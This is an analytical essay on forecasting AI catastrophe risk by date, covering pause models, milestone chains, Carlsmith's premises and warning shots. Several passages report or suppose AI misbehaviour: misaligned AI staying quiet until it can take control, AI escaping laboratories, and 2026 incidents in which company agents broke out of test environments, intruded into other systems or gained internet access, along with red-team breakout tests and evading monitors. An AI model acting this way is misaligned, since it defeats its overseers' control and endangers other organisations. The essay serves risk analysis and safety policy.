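Delaying the pause helps noticeably only if both assumptions hold. A rising yield isn't enough on its own, because knowledge gained later protects less of the path. Even in the last row, choosing the best month for the pause lowers the risk by only 3 points, while pausing at all lowers it by 45.

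Capability is also still low at month 9.2, when the index has reached only 0.18, less than a fifth of the way to top-expert-dominating AI. The yield is then 22 percent higher than at the start. So in this scenario, even a strong version of the case for studying more capable models doesn't support waiting for a model close to that level. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best start in the last row moves to month 26, and choosing it gains 6 points.

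A pause can lower the risk in this model even if safety research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps growing while the company waits, so when the company resumes, it passes through the dangerous levels faster and accumulates less state risk. Without progress in safety research, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk by 4.7 points, but one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. The benefit depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If the hazard were convex in speed, the faster progress after the pause could make the pause harmful.

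### Keeping a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government might promise both to cap the monthly hazard and to limit the delay, so that a rival country doesn't take the lead. Gan asks how productive safety research has to be for a regulator to keep both promises. He caps three companies' combined hazard at 0.0492 a month and allows no milestone to arrive more than 12 months late.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Knowledge has to cut it by that factor, which takes 5.8 halvings.
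2. At the fitted yield, with all computing power in safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months. The whole reduction takes 17.2 months.
3. The takeoff may last at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 allowed.
4. If research is less productive than the fit assumes, the 17.2 months lengthen in proportion. They exceed 30 once productivity falls below 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value.

Below 0.57, no policy can keep both promises. Reaching 0.57 doesn't guarantee success, because the calculation assumes that all computing power goes to safety for the whole period, with none left to build the next model. Gan finds a policy that works at 0.69, and nobody knows whether one exists between 0.57 and 0.69. Under Gan's policy, the company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the original path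 needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 0.69, this leaves an 8 percent risk of losing control. Customers also get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

The result depends on whether knowledge carries over. If half of it no longer applies at the top, the policy needs 7% more than the fitted productivity. Assuming a lower full-speed risk doesn't change the thresholds if the ceiling is lowered in proportion.

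The year-long pause cuts the total risk to 15 percent but breaks this monthly ceiling, because most of the remaining risk falls in the last three months. To keep the final models under the ceiling, the pause would have to last about five months longer than the deadline allows.

Slowing down can raise the risk when research is weak. Gan simulates a company that slows down whenever its hazard reaches a ceiling, with the full-speed risk held at 75 percent. With a quarter of the fitted research productivity, the company falls 52 months behind and the risk rises to 95 percent, because even a capped hazard adds up over so many months. Fixing the shares of computing power instead, with a quarter for safety and 7.7 percent for capability research, keeps the delay to 12 months and cuts the risk to about 60 percent. Fixed shares make the delay more predictable than a hazard ceiling does, but they leave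 the risk uncertain. If research achieves nothing, they raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points because the company spends longer at every capability level.

### Bostrom's case for speed, then a pause

Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it in full, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He judges the options only by the interests of people alive today, a standard philosophers call person-affecting. The catastrophe in his models is the death of everyone.

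His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. An average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. If it is launched, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy unless the chance of extinction is above 97 percent. This threshold falls to 33 percent if superintelligence only extends the remaining 40 years to 60.

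In his next model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. The risk at launch is p, research reduces it at rate r, and the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁.

1. Waiting a short time costs about m₀ − m₁ of the value of a successful launch, because some people die before they can benefit.
2. Waiting also improves the chance of success, since p falls at rate r and the people who die in the meantime would have faced the risk anyway. This benefit is p × (m₀ + r).
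3. Waiting pays while the benefit is larger than the cost, so the best moment to launch is when p has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With a 40-year life expectancy, m₀, the yearly chance that a living person dies, is 0.025. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 19 percent, and people starting from a 40 percent risk should wait about seven years. Binder's rule has the same form but counts only threats to humanity as a whole. With the same starting risk and a threat of 0.1 percent a year, it gave a wait of 37 years. Almost all of the difference arises because the yearly chance that humanity dies out is much smaller than the yearly chance that a living person dies.

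The formula's recommended wait before launch is longest when safety progress is moderate. From a 50 percent starting risk, the wait is zero if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, about nine years if it falls by 10 percent, and about four if it falls by 50 percent. Slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify waiting, while fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

When the safety windfall is included, the best plan is generally to hurry and then pause. A month of research is most valuable just after an AGI-ready system exists, so the best pause usually comes then and lasts from a few months to a few years. In some cases it is better to speed up the earlier phase to reach the windfall sooner. In a further version of the model, researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by another 20 percent, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment.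 The best launch date then depends on the results, coming earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

This seems to contradict Gan's finding that late pauses do harm, but the two models treat the waiting period differently. In Bostrom's model, an undeployed system can't cause a catastrophe, and people waiting for it die only of ordinary causes. He also considers a rise in ordinary deaths around that time, which shortens the pause. In Gan's model, the system is running during the pause and may escape control at any moment. The disagreement is therefore over how safely a company can hold a nearly finished superintelligence while studying it. Neither paper offers evidence on this question.

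The obvious reply to Bostrom is to reject his premise. Anyone who cares whether humanity has a future will accept a much longer wait, and he notes that his own 2003 paper found that very long delays could be best from that standpoint if they lowered existential risk. His advice for people alive today also varies with age. At the same rate of safety progress, a person with ten years left should accept a launch at a 48 percent risk, while a person with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 percent. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour the old and the ill, and so an earlier launch.

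Another reply accepts the premise but doubts that safety research will lower the risk much. Bostrom is responding partly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues for a global ban on advanced AI because they think misaligned superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. His model also supports a ban if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research barely lowers it. Their dispute is then about how fast the research lowers the risk, a rate his formulas take as given.

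The practical objection seems to me the most serious for anyone forecasting risk by date, though Bostrom acknowledges much of it. The plan needs someone who can stop once AGI is ready. He says it is unclear which company leads, and that any lead amounts to a few months. He also lists many ways a pause can backfire. For example, it can come too early and discredit the next one, or move the work to less careful countries. If people hurry to AGI and then can't pause, they end up in the first row of the invented table above, with early arrival, a fast passage and the most hazard left.

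### The missing measurement

Gan writes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard. Doing so would require estimating the hazard of takeover before and after the research, and no one has observed that hazard. Researchers can show that a new method makes a model deceive its testers less often, but they can't yet say how much that lowers the chance of losing control, or whether the method will still work on a much stronger model.

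Safety research is also hard to define, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it more capable. In a version of Gan's model where a fifth of the computing power spent on safety also advances capability, a year's pause with safety work cuts the risk by 49 points instead of 55, and the hazard ceiling raises the risk by 24 points instead of lowering it.

The Metaculus forecasts of risk by arrival date allow a rough comparison with Gan's yield. They fall from 50 percent for AGI in 2025–29 to 28 percent for the 2030s, so the cumulative hazard drops from 0.69 to 0.33 over about 90 months, or 0.8 percent a month, a tenth of Gan's yield. The two rates describe different periods, and some of the Metaculus decline probably reflects slower takeoffs. Both could be right if a month of safety research during the takeoff reduces the hazard as much as ten months of preparation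 beforehand. If the lower rate also applied during the takeoff, the 12-month pause that cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent would cut it only to 68 percent.

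## Chains of milestones with a risk at each stage

A milestone chain lists capability levels in the order a forecaster expects AI to reach them. The stretch between two neighbouring milestones is a stage. The forecaster gives a timeline distribution for the first milestone and another for the length of each stage. Each stage also has a stage risk, the probability that a catastrophe happens during that stage given that none has happened before it. Unlike a forecast built on one milestone and one conditional risk, a chain accounts for the order of the levels. The order matters because safety research done early in a takeoff protects people at the later levels only if the world survives the earlier ones.

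### Adding up dates and risks

In any single scenario, a milestone's arrival date is the arrival date of the first milestone plus the lengths of the stages in between. Medians don't always add up this way. Suppose that two stages each have a 60 percent chance of lasting one year and a 40 percent chance of lasting six. Each has a median length of one year, but if their lengths are independent, the median for both together is seven years, because only 36 percent of scenarios have two short stages. If a short first stage always came with a short second stage, the median total would be two years.

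A catastrophe can happen in a stage only if the world has survived every earlier stage, so each stage adds to the total risk its own risk multiplied by the chance of getting that far. The example below uses invented risks of 5, 15 and 40 percent for three stages that end in superintelligence, and it assumes that AI reaches the first milestone.

| Stage | Stage risk | Chance of reaching the stage | Contribution to the total |
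|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 5% | 100% | 5 points |
| Superhuman AI Researcher to top-expert-dominating AI | 15% | 95% | 14.25 points |
| Top-expert-dominating AI to superintelligence | 40% | 80.75% | 32.3 points |
| Whole chain | | | 51.55 points |

The total risk is about 51.6 percent, of which 32.3 points come from the last stage. Adding the three stage risks would give 60 percent. The remaining risk falls from 51.6 percent at the start to 49 percent after a safe first stage and 40 percent after a safe second one. An undated p(doom) would therefore fall at each milestone while the danger over the next year or two rose.

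If defensive progress before the last stage halves that stage's cumulative hazard of 0.51, its risk falls from 40 percent to 22.5 percent. The last stage then contributes 18.2 points, and the total falls to 37.5 percent. Halving the hazard of the first stage would lower the total only to 50.3 percent, and halving that of the middle stage would lower it to 47.4 percent. In Gan's model, safety research at its usual level would take about eight months to halve all later hazard. If the world spent those eight months waiting, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month, the total would be 42.3 percent.

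To spread a total over calendar years, the forecaster needs the probability that each stage has ended by year T. Call it G_i(T) for stage i, and let r_i be the stage risk. If each stage's risk counts at the end of the stage, the dated forecast is

P(T) = Σ r_i × (1 − r_1) × ... × (1 − r_(i−1)) × G_i(T)

In the next table, the Automated Coder arrives at the start of 2028 (40 percent probability), 2031 (30 percent), 2036 (20 percent) or 2045 (10 percent). Each stage is equally likely to last one year or three, independently of the others.

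| Catastrophe by end of | Stage risks of 5, 15 and 40% | Hazard of the last stage halved |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 2032 | 14.6% | 11.7% |
| 2035 | 28.6% | 21.5% |
| 2040 | 42.5% | 31.2% |
| 2050 | 49.9% | 36.5% |
| Ever | 51.6% | 37.5% |

The defences lower the 2030 figure by less than one point, because few scenarios reach the last stage by then, but they lower the 2040 figure by 11 points. A government that judged them only by their effect over the next few years would see almost no benefit.

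The assumption that stage lengths are independent matters most for the early years. In the example, it gives a 12.6 percent risk in the first three years after the Automated Coder. If the three stages were instead all short or all long, that risk would be 28.3 percent, though the eventual total would be the same. The formula also assumes that a stage's risk doesn't depend on its length. If some of the stage's risk is state risk, the forecaster needs a separate stage risk for each length.

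### The AI Futures Project's chain

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a chain of five milestones. The first two are the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher. The third is the Superintelligent AI Researcher, which leads a company's best human researcher by twice as much as that researcher leads the median one. The fourth is Top-expert-dominating AI. The fifth is artificial superintelligence, which leads the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they lead the median professional. The model simulates AI's ability to do AI research, and the project calls its translation of that ability into general ability very rough.

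Each stage's pace depends on different factors. Once AI has automated coding, the main limits are the computing power available for experiments and AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. After the Superhuman AI Researcher, the pace depends on whether better taste produces still better taste quickly enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Eli Lifland's median settings it doesn't, and from improvements in taste alone, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of simulations, the doublings get faster. Simulated progress from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence therefore takes only a few months in some runs, while in others it is slow and has to wait for more computing power.

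In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within one year and a 60 percent chance within three. The model's figures were 26 and 43 percent. He raised them mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. With his figures, at least 15 points of the 51.6 percent risk in the invented chain above would fall in the first year after the Automated Coder, and at least 31 points in the first three years, provided that fast takeoffs were no more dangerous than slow ones.

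The project has revised the date of its first milestone much more than the gaps between milestones. In April 2026 Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the AI Futures Project moved its medians for top-expert-dominating AI earlier by roughly the same amount, about a year and a half. In August the AI Futures Project changed the model so that a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead also adjusted his own forecast by hand. He capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, with an equal chance of each, because automated chip production would probably shorten the slowest ones. In a quarter of simulations he set a minimum of six months, in case real research has delays that the model omits.

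*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the forecasts on the project's website as of 25 October 2026. The medians for the takeoff period, from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, run from 9 to 18 months, and the 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Gan's 18-month scenario therefore matches the longest median but is much shorter than any of the 90th percentiles. The long tail has a large effect on state risk. At a constant hazard of 0.01 a month, a takeoff of 18 months carries a 16 percent risk, and one of 15.5 years carries 84 percent. The second figure is probably much too high, because a slow takeoff would leave time to reduce the hazard, but a forecaster who enters only the median length leaves out the added risk of a long takeoff altogether.

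These October gaps are older than the dates that Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues published in November. The most confident of them now gives a 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028, so in most of that person's scenarios it arrives in the same year as the Superhuman AI Researcher. Combining the November dates with the October gaps would mix two views of how fast AI improves itself.

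Stage lengths may also depend on when takeoff happens. In the December model, earlier takeoffs tend to be faster, which matches Forethought's view. Kokotajlo doubted this and suggested that a late takeoff could be extremely fast because companies would have accumulated so much computing power by then. If he is right, the last stages could be short even when they come late, which weakens the usual assumption that later is safer.

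A chain also assumes that AI reaches the milestones in order. In August Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If that holds up, AI has completed part of the second stage before reaching the first milestone, and the gap between the first two milestones may be short.

Forecasters also have to decide where the chain ends, since other developers may still be advancing when the first reaches the last milestone. Gan simulates a race between two countries, with the follower six months behind. The risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if the first to finish makes both safe, and 99 percent if the follower's takeoff also runs to completion. If both countries pause for two years while safety research continues, these risks fall to 7 and 79 percent.

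### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known multi-step estimate of AI risk resembles a milestone chain but isn't one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, estimates how likely misaligned AI is to permanently disempower humanity by 2070. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans. The paper divides the argument into six premises and assigns each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

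| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
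| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In Carlsmith's argument, a catastrophe requires every premise to hold, so multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the risk. In a milestone chain, a catastrophe at any stage is enough, so the risk is one minus the product of the probabilities of surviving each stage. Carlsmith's premises also share a single deadline, so his 5 percent estimate covers a catastrophe in 2031 as well as one in 2069.

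A forecaster could date Carlsmith's estimate by treating its first premise as a timeline. The probabilities of the other five premises multiply to 7.9 percent, which is the risk of catastrophe given that the systems in the first premise are possible. If those systems had a 50 percent chance of being possible by 2030, the risk from systems arriving by then would be about 4 percent, though the catastrophe would come some time later. This assumes that the other premises are just as likely if the systems arrive early, which Carlsmith never claimed.

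In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He didn't publish new figures for the premises, but even if he had become certain that such systems would be possible by 2070, the product would have been only 7.9 percent. He must therefore have raised at least one of the other five premises. Small increases are enough to pass 10 percent, since adding 10 points to each of the first five premises gives 12 percent. Subtracting 10 points from each gives 1.8 percent.

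### Objections to multiplying many steps

People avoid extreme probabilities, and multiplying many cautious answers can give an extreme result. Someone who is nearly certain of six steps might write 90 percent for each, which gives 53 percent overall, while 99 percent for each would give 94 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent. Trump won, which proves little by itself, but the reasoning was faulty anyway, because surviving five stages shows strength that should raise a candidate's chances in the sixth.

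Some evidence suggests that the bias is moderate for AI risk. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist's entry in a 2022 essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, includes a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. They gave a probability for each step of a version of Carlsmith's argument and also estimated the overall risk directly. The average answers for the steps multiply to 18.7 percent, while the average direct estimate was 23.2 percent. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6 and 39.1 percent. Multiplying therefore gave an answer about a fifth to a quarter lower, a much smaller gap than in Silver's case. But respondents answered both kinds of question in the same survey, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

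The direct estimate isn't necessarily the better one, either. A vivid story of how AI takes over can seem likelier than its parts allow, and splitting it up can expose a step that few people believe. In a milestone chain, the forecaster splits up survival instead of catastrophe, so the same caution raises the estimate of risk. Someone who divides the takeoff into ten stages and refuses to put any of them below 5 percent gets a total of about 40 percent without believing that any one stage is dangerous. A useful test is to estimate the risk from both a list of steps to catastrophe and a list of steps to survival, because the gap between the two answers shows the size of the bias.

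Another objection is that the steps are correlated. If alignment turns out to be hard, for example, AI systems are more likely to seek power and also more likely to succeed. Carlsmith's format allows for this, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, but those probabilities are hard to estimate. By the fifth premise, a forecaster has to judge whether people would regain control in a world where AI has already caused $1 trillion of damage. The damage is a sign that the AI is dangerous, but it would also alarm governments, so the forecaster could need to adjust the probability up or down.

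Correlation between the risks at different milestones lowers the total risk. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, there is no risk at any stage, and if it is hard, the stage risks are 10, 30 and 80 percent. The average risks are 5, 15 and 40 percent, as in the first example, but the total is 43.7 percent instead of 51.6. Surviving the first two stages is evidence that alignment is easy, which lowers the risk at the last stage from 40 to 31 percent. A forecaster who correctly estimates the risk at each stage given survival of the earlier ones gets 43.7 percent without any correction, but one who asks a different expert about each stage in isolation is likely to get 51.6.

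Finally, a list of steps can miss routes that skip one. Carlsmith's calculation counts the failure of any premise as safety. Yet an AI could escape from a laboratory before anyone deployed it, or take control without first causing $1 trillion of visible damage. A careless company could also deploy a misaligned system even if aligned ones were not much harder to build. Cases where a premise fails make up 95 percent of the total, so if other routes led to catastrophe in just 3 percent of them, the overall risk would rise from 5 to 8 percent. Carlsmith's number can fairly be defended as the risk from one threat model, with the others to be estimated separately, but that defence does not justify quoting it as the whole risk from AI.

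### The case for a much lower estimate

The same health economist used the survey to argue that most people overestimate the risk. The essay's best estimate is that, if AGI is invented, the probability of out-of-control AGI causing a catastrophe is about 1.6 percent. The Future Fund's own estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 15 percent, and it had said an estimate of 3 percent would change its plans.

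| Step in the survey, each assuming the ones before it | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to cause great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
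| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |

The third step separates loss of control from deliberate misuse, and the survey drops Carlsmith's 2070 deadline. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have found no sign of alien civilisations. It draws a value for each step from the range of plausible ones, multiplies the draws, and repeats the process many times. This produces a distribution of possible risks, whereas multiplying one best guess for each step would produce a single figure. One low draw makes the product low, so low-risk results are common. The essay's author concludes that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent.

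In an invented example of the method, each of three independent steps is equally likely to have a probability of 5 or 95 percent.

| Steps at 95% | Share of worlds | Risk in those worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 8 | 86% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 4.5% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.24% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.01% |

The risk is below 5 percent in seven worlds out of eight. But nobody knows which world is the real one, so the probability of catastrophe is the average over all of them, 12.5 percent. Multiplying the average for each step, 50 percent three times over, gives the same figure. This is true whenever the draws are independent, however wide the uncertainty, so the survey's averages still imply a risk of about 19 percent. The 1.6 percent is the risk in a typical world, and using it as the probability of catastrophe leaves out most of the danger, which is in the atypical worlds. A dated forecast needs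 the average because it has to state the chance that the event happens.

The independent draws are another weakness, because they can combine one respondent's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about disempowerment, producing worlds that neither believes in. If the three steps in the example were always high together or low together, half of the worlds would have a risk of 86 percent and the average would be 43 percent. The essay also lists faults in the survey. For instance, respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, and only some allowed for other existential risks.

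The essay is right that the spread matters for deciding what to do. If the risk is 19 percent in every scenario, the most useful research is different than if the world is either nearly safe or nearly doomed. In the second case it is valuable to find out early which it is, and the essay recommends moving effort from predicting when AGI will arrive to questions such as how likely alignment is to be easy.

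The paper's claim that the spread points towards low risk assumes that every step has to happen, and the author acknowledges that the results hold only under specific assumptions about structure. In a milestone chain, a catastrophe can happen at any stage. If each of three stages independently has a risk that is equally likely to be 5 or 95 percent, the total risk is above 95 percent in seven cases out of eight. The same method, applied to the same amount of uncertainty, would then support the conclusion that catastrophe is likely.

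## Warning shots that slow later development

Stage risks, like risk curves, are usually based on the assumption that people will handle each advance in AI much as they handled the last one. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could change what people do. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term more narrowly as a public display of misalignment that isn't existential. That leaves out incidents a company keeps to itself, though these may still change how the company works.

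A warning shot can affect a dated forecast in three ways:

- It can delay later milestones, if companies pause or governments restrict them. Arrival probabilities then move to later years, which lowers the risk by any given date even if AI is just as dangerous when it arrives.
- It can raise spending on defences, which lowers the conditional risk at later capability levels.
- It is evidence about how dangerous AI already is at the current level, and this usually raises the forecast.

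In an invented example, a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. The risk of AI takeover is 75 percent in the dangerous world and 20 percent in the safe one. An early warning shot has an 80 percent chance of happening in the dangerous world and a 20 percent chance in the safe one. If people respond to the warning shot, they halve the remaining hazard.

| When the forecaster makes the forecast | Nobody ever responds | People respond half the time |
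|---|---|---|
| Before the period in which a warning could come | 47.5% | 42.0% |
| Just after a warning | 64.0% | 53.1% |
| After the period has passed without a warning | 31.0% | 31.0% |

The possibility that people will respond to a warning lowers the initial forecast from 47.5 to 42 percent. If a warning occurs, the forecast rises to 53.1 percent, because the forecaster now thinks the world is probably the dangerous one. Even if people were certain to respond, the forecast would still rise, from 36.6 to 42.1 percent. An incident can therefore make people safer even if the forecast goes up afterward.

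### A model of warnings and responses

How much warning shots reduce risk depends on how often they come compared with catastrophes, how likely people are to respond, and how much hazard a response removes. In the simplest case, there is one early warning. Suppose the risk is 75 percent without a response, people respond half the time, and a response halves the remaining hazard. A response then cuts the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.693, which lowers the risk to 50 percent. The overall risk is the average of 50 and 75 percent, or 62.5 percent.

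This example assumes that the warning always comes before any of the danger. In a more general model, warnings occur at R times the rate of catastrophes, each warning has a chance u of prompting a response, and the first response removes a fraction f of the remaining hazard.

1. Measure progress through the dangerous period by the cumulative hazard x, which runs from 0 to H.
2. For each unit of x, catastrophes come at a rate of 1 and warnings that draw a response come at a rate of k = R × u. The chance that neither has happened by x is e^(−(1+k)x).
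3. If a response comes at x, the hazard still ahead falls from H − x to (1 − f) × (H − x).
4. Adding up the chances of survival over every possible x, and over the case where no response ever comes, gives

P = 1 − [k × e^(−(1−f)H) + f × e^(−(1+k)H)] / (k + f)

The table uses the same 75 percent risk, and each response halves the remaining hazard. In the middle column, each warning has an independent 50 percent chance of drawing a response. In the last column, people are equally likely to respond to the first warning or to ignore every warning.

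| Warnings for each catastrophe (R) | Separate chance each time | Respond at once or never |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74.2% | 74.3% |
| 1 | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| 4 | 59.7% | 65.3% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.7% |

Frequent warnings reduce the risk much more if each one has a separate chance of persuading people. If some governments and companies would ignore every warning, the risk in the last column never falls below 62.5 percent, however many warnings there are. The size of the response matters at least as much. With ten warnings for each catastrophe and a separate chance each time, the risk is still 71.8 percent if a response removes only a tenth of the remaining hazard.

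### The argument that warnings change little

The best-known argument against relying on warnings is in Soares (2022), *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. In early 2021, Soares had advised people to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. COVID-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, making it a far stronger warning than most people expect from AI. Soares thought it should have been easy to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, because it had little commercial support and often depended on public money. But governments kept funding it. Soares concluded that governments would respond even less well to an AI warning, because AI has enormous economic forces behind it and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

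He considers two counter-arguments. One is that AI may need only modest help from governments, a view he says he doesn't really understand. The other is that advisers who take these risks seriously were too junior to be heard in 2021 and may have more influence by 2041. He has some sympathy for the second argument, but thinks anyone who relies on it has to explain why they would be so much more effective by then.

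Readers replied that one failure is weak evidence. Governments acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001, fixed the Y2K computer bug before it did much harm, and paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme. One commenter suggested that governments respond better when the harm is sudden, it could affect decision-makers personally, and a workable response already exists. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, so he kept perhaps a 10 percent hope that governments would behave sensibly on AI. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than any of those problems, and that governments would have to do better than they ever have.

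In the model, this dispute is about u and f for governments. Another commenter suggested that a warning might lead AI companies to slow down without any change in the law, giving safety researchers a couple more years. Soares's argument barely addresses this possibility.

But companies in a race may have little reason to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players racing to deploy AGI. A catastrophe harms both players equally whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when each player compares deploying first with deploying second. In a winner-takes-all race, a player deploys once the prize is worth more than I/π, where I is the cost of deployment and π is the chance that the AGI is aligned. If a warning shot persuades both players that a catastrophe would be twice as harmful, this threshold stays the same because neither I nor π changes. If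 it lowers their estimate of π from 80 to 60 percent, the prize has to be a third larger before they deploy.

A warning can even speed up the race. If each player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, greater fear of catastrophe gives each more reason to get there first. The paper therefore predicts that voluntary pauses will fail and suggests making companies post a large sum that they forfeit if they deploy AGI without independent safety certification. Soares's pessimism about governments applies to that proposal too, since only a government could impose it.

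### Misaligned AI that gives no warning

A misaligned AI that expects to be able to take control later has a reason to behave well until then. Early writers on AI safety, especially Yudkowsky and Bostrom, expected humans to lose control soon after everything had seemed fine. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this expectation looks weaker now, partly because AI abilities are uneven and the takeoff may be slow. A system that is good at hacking but bad at judging when it will be caught could reveal its aims before it can take control.

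Warnings keep most of their benefit even if only weak systems produce them. With ten warnings for each catastrophe and a separate chance of a response to each warning, the risk is 54.5 percent. If all warnings stop after the first quarter of the cumulative hazard, the risk rises only to 56.9 percent, because early responses protect people for longer. The objection is much stronger if AI passes through the clumsy stage too quickly for anyone to notice, or if people dismiss early warnings because the systems involved were weak.

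Warning shots are easy to dismiss because people have to interpret them. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a warning moves only people who have already worked out what it would mean, and that the world has wasted several because even experts disagreed about what they were seeing. A comment on it quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely in 2023 that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. Because nothing terrible has happened yet, a sceptic can call the same event a minor bug. This supports agreeing in advance which events should trigger which responses.

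According to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a convincing warning shot would require an AI to show impressive technical ability and subvert security measures in a way that only misalignment and an attempt to escape could explain. It would not be enough for an AI to sometimes write insecure code, or to talk about escaping when prompted to.

### Fixes that hide the symptom

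A response can also suppress warnings without reducing the danger. Suppose warnings come at four times the rate of catastrophes and each has an independent 50 percent chance of drawing a response. The risk of catastrophe is then 59.7 percent. If a company patches its systems at the start in a way that prevents nine out of ten warnings but makes the AI no safer, the risk rises to 72.2 percent. The shortage of warnings also looks like evidence of safety.

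EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* simulates a version of this problem with two pools of AI labour, one cooperative and one uncooperative. Its inputs include the share of current misbehaviour that people's detection and correction methods cover, and how quickly those methods work. Faster correction doesn't help with misbehaviour that the methods don't cover.

Superficial fixes, such as cutting off internet access, can still give a company more time, since an AI that can't reach the internet can do less damage whatever its aims. Their value depends on whether the company also investigates why the model tried to escape and keeps looking for misbehaviour its monitors might miss.

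### The responses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped or strayed outside their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. IFP, a US think tank, discusses these incidents in a report on automated AI research. The incidents come close to the standard for a convincing warning, though people can still disagree about whether misalignment is the only explanation.

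OpenAI responded first by pausing frontier training and moving resources towards safety, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) said the pause lasted two weeks. It covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for models that OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

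Another incident followed within weeks, in September, when an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses. It said it had found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding from its monitors.

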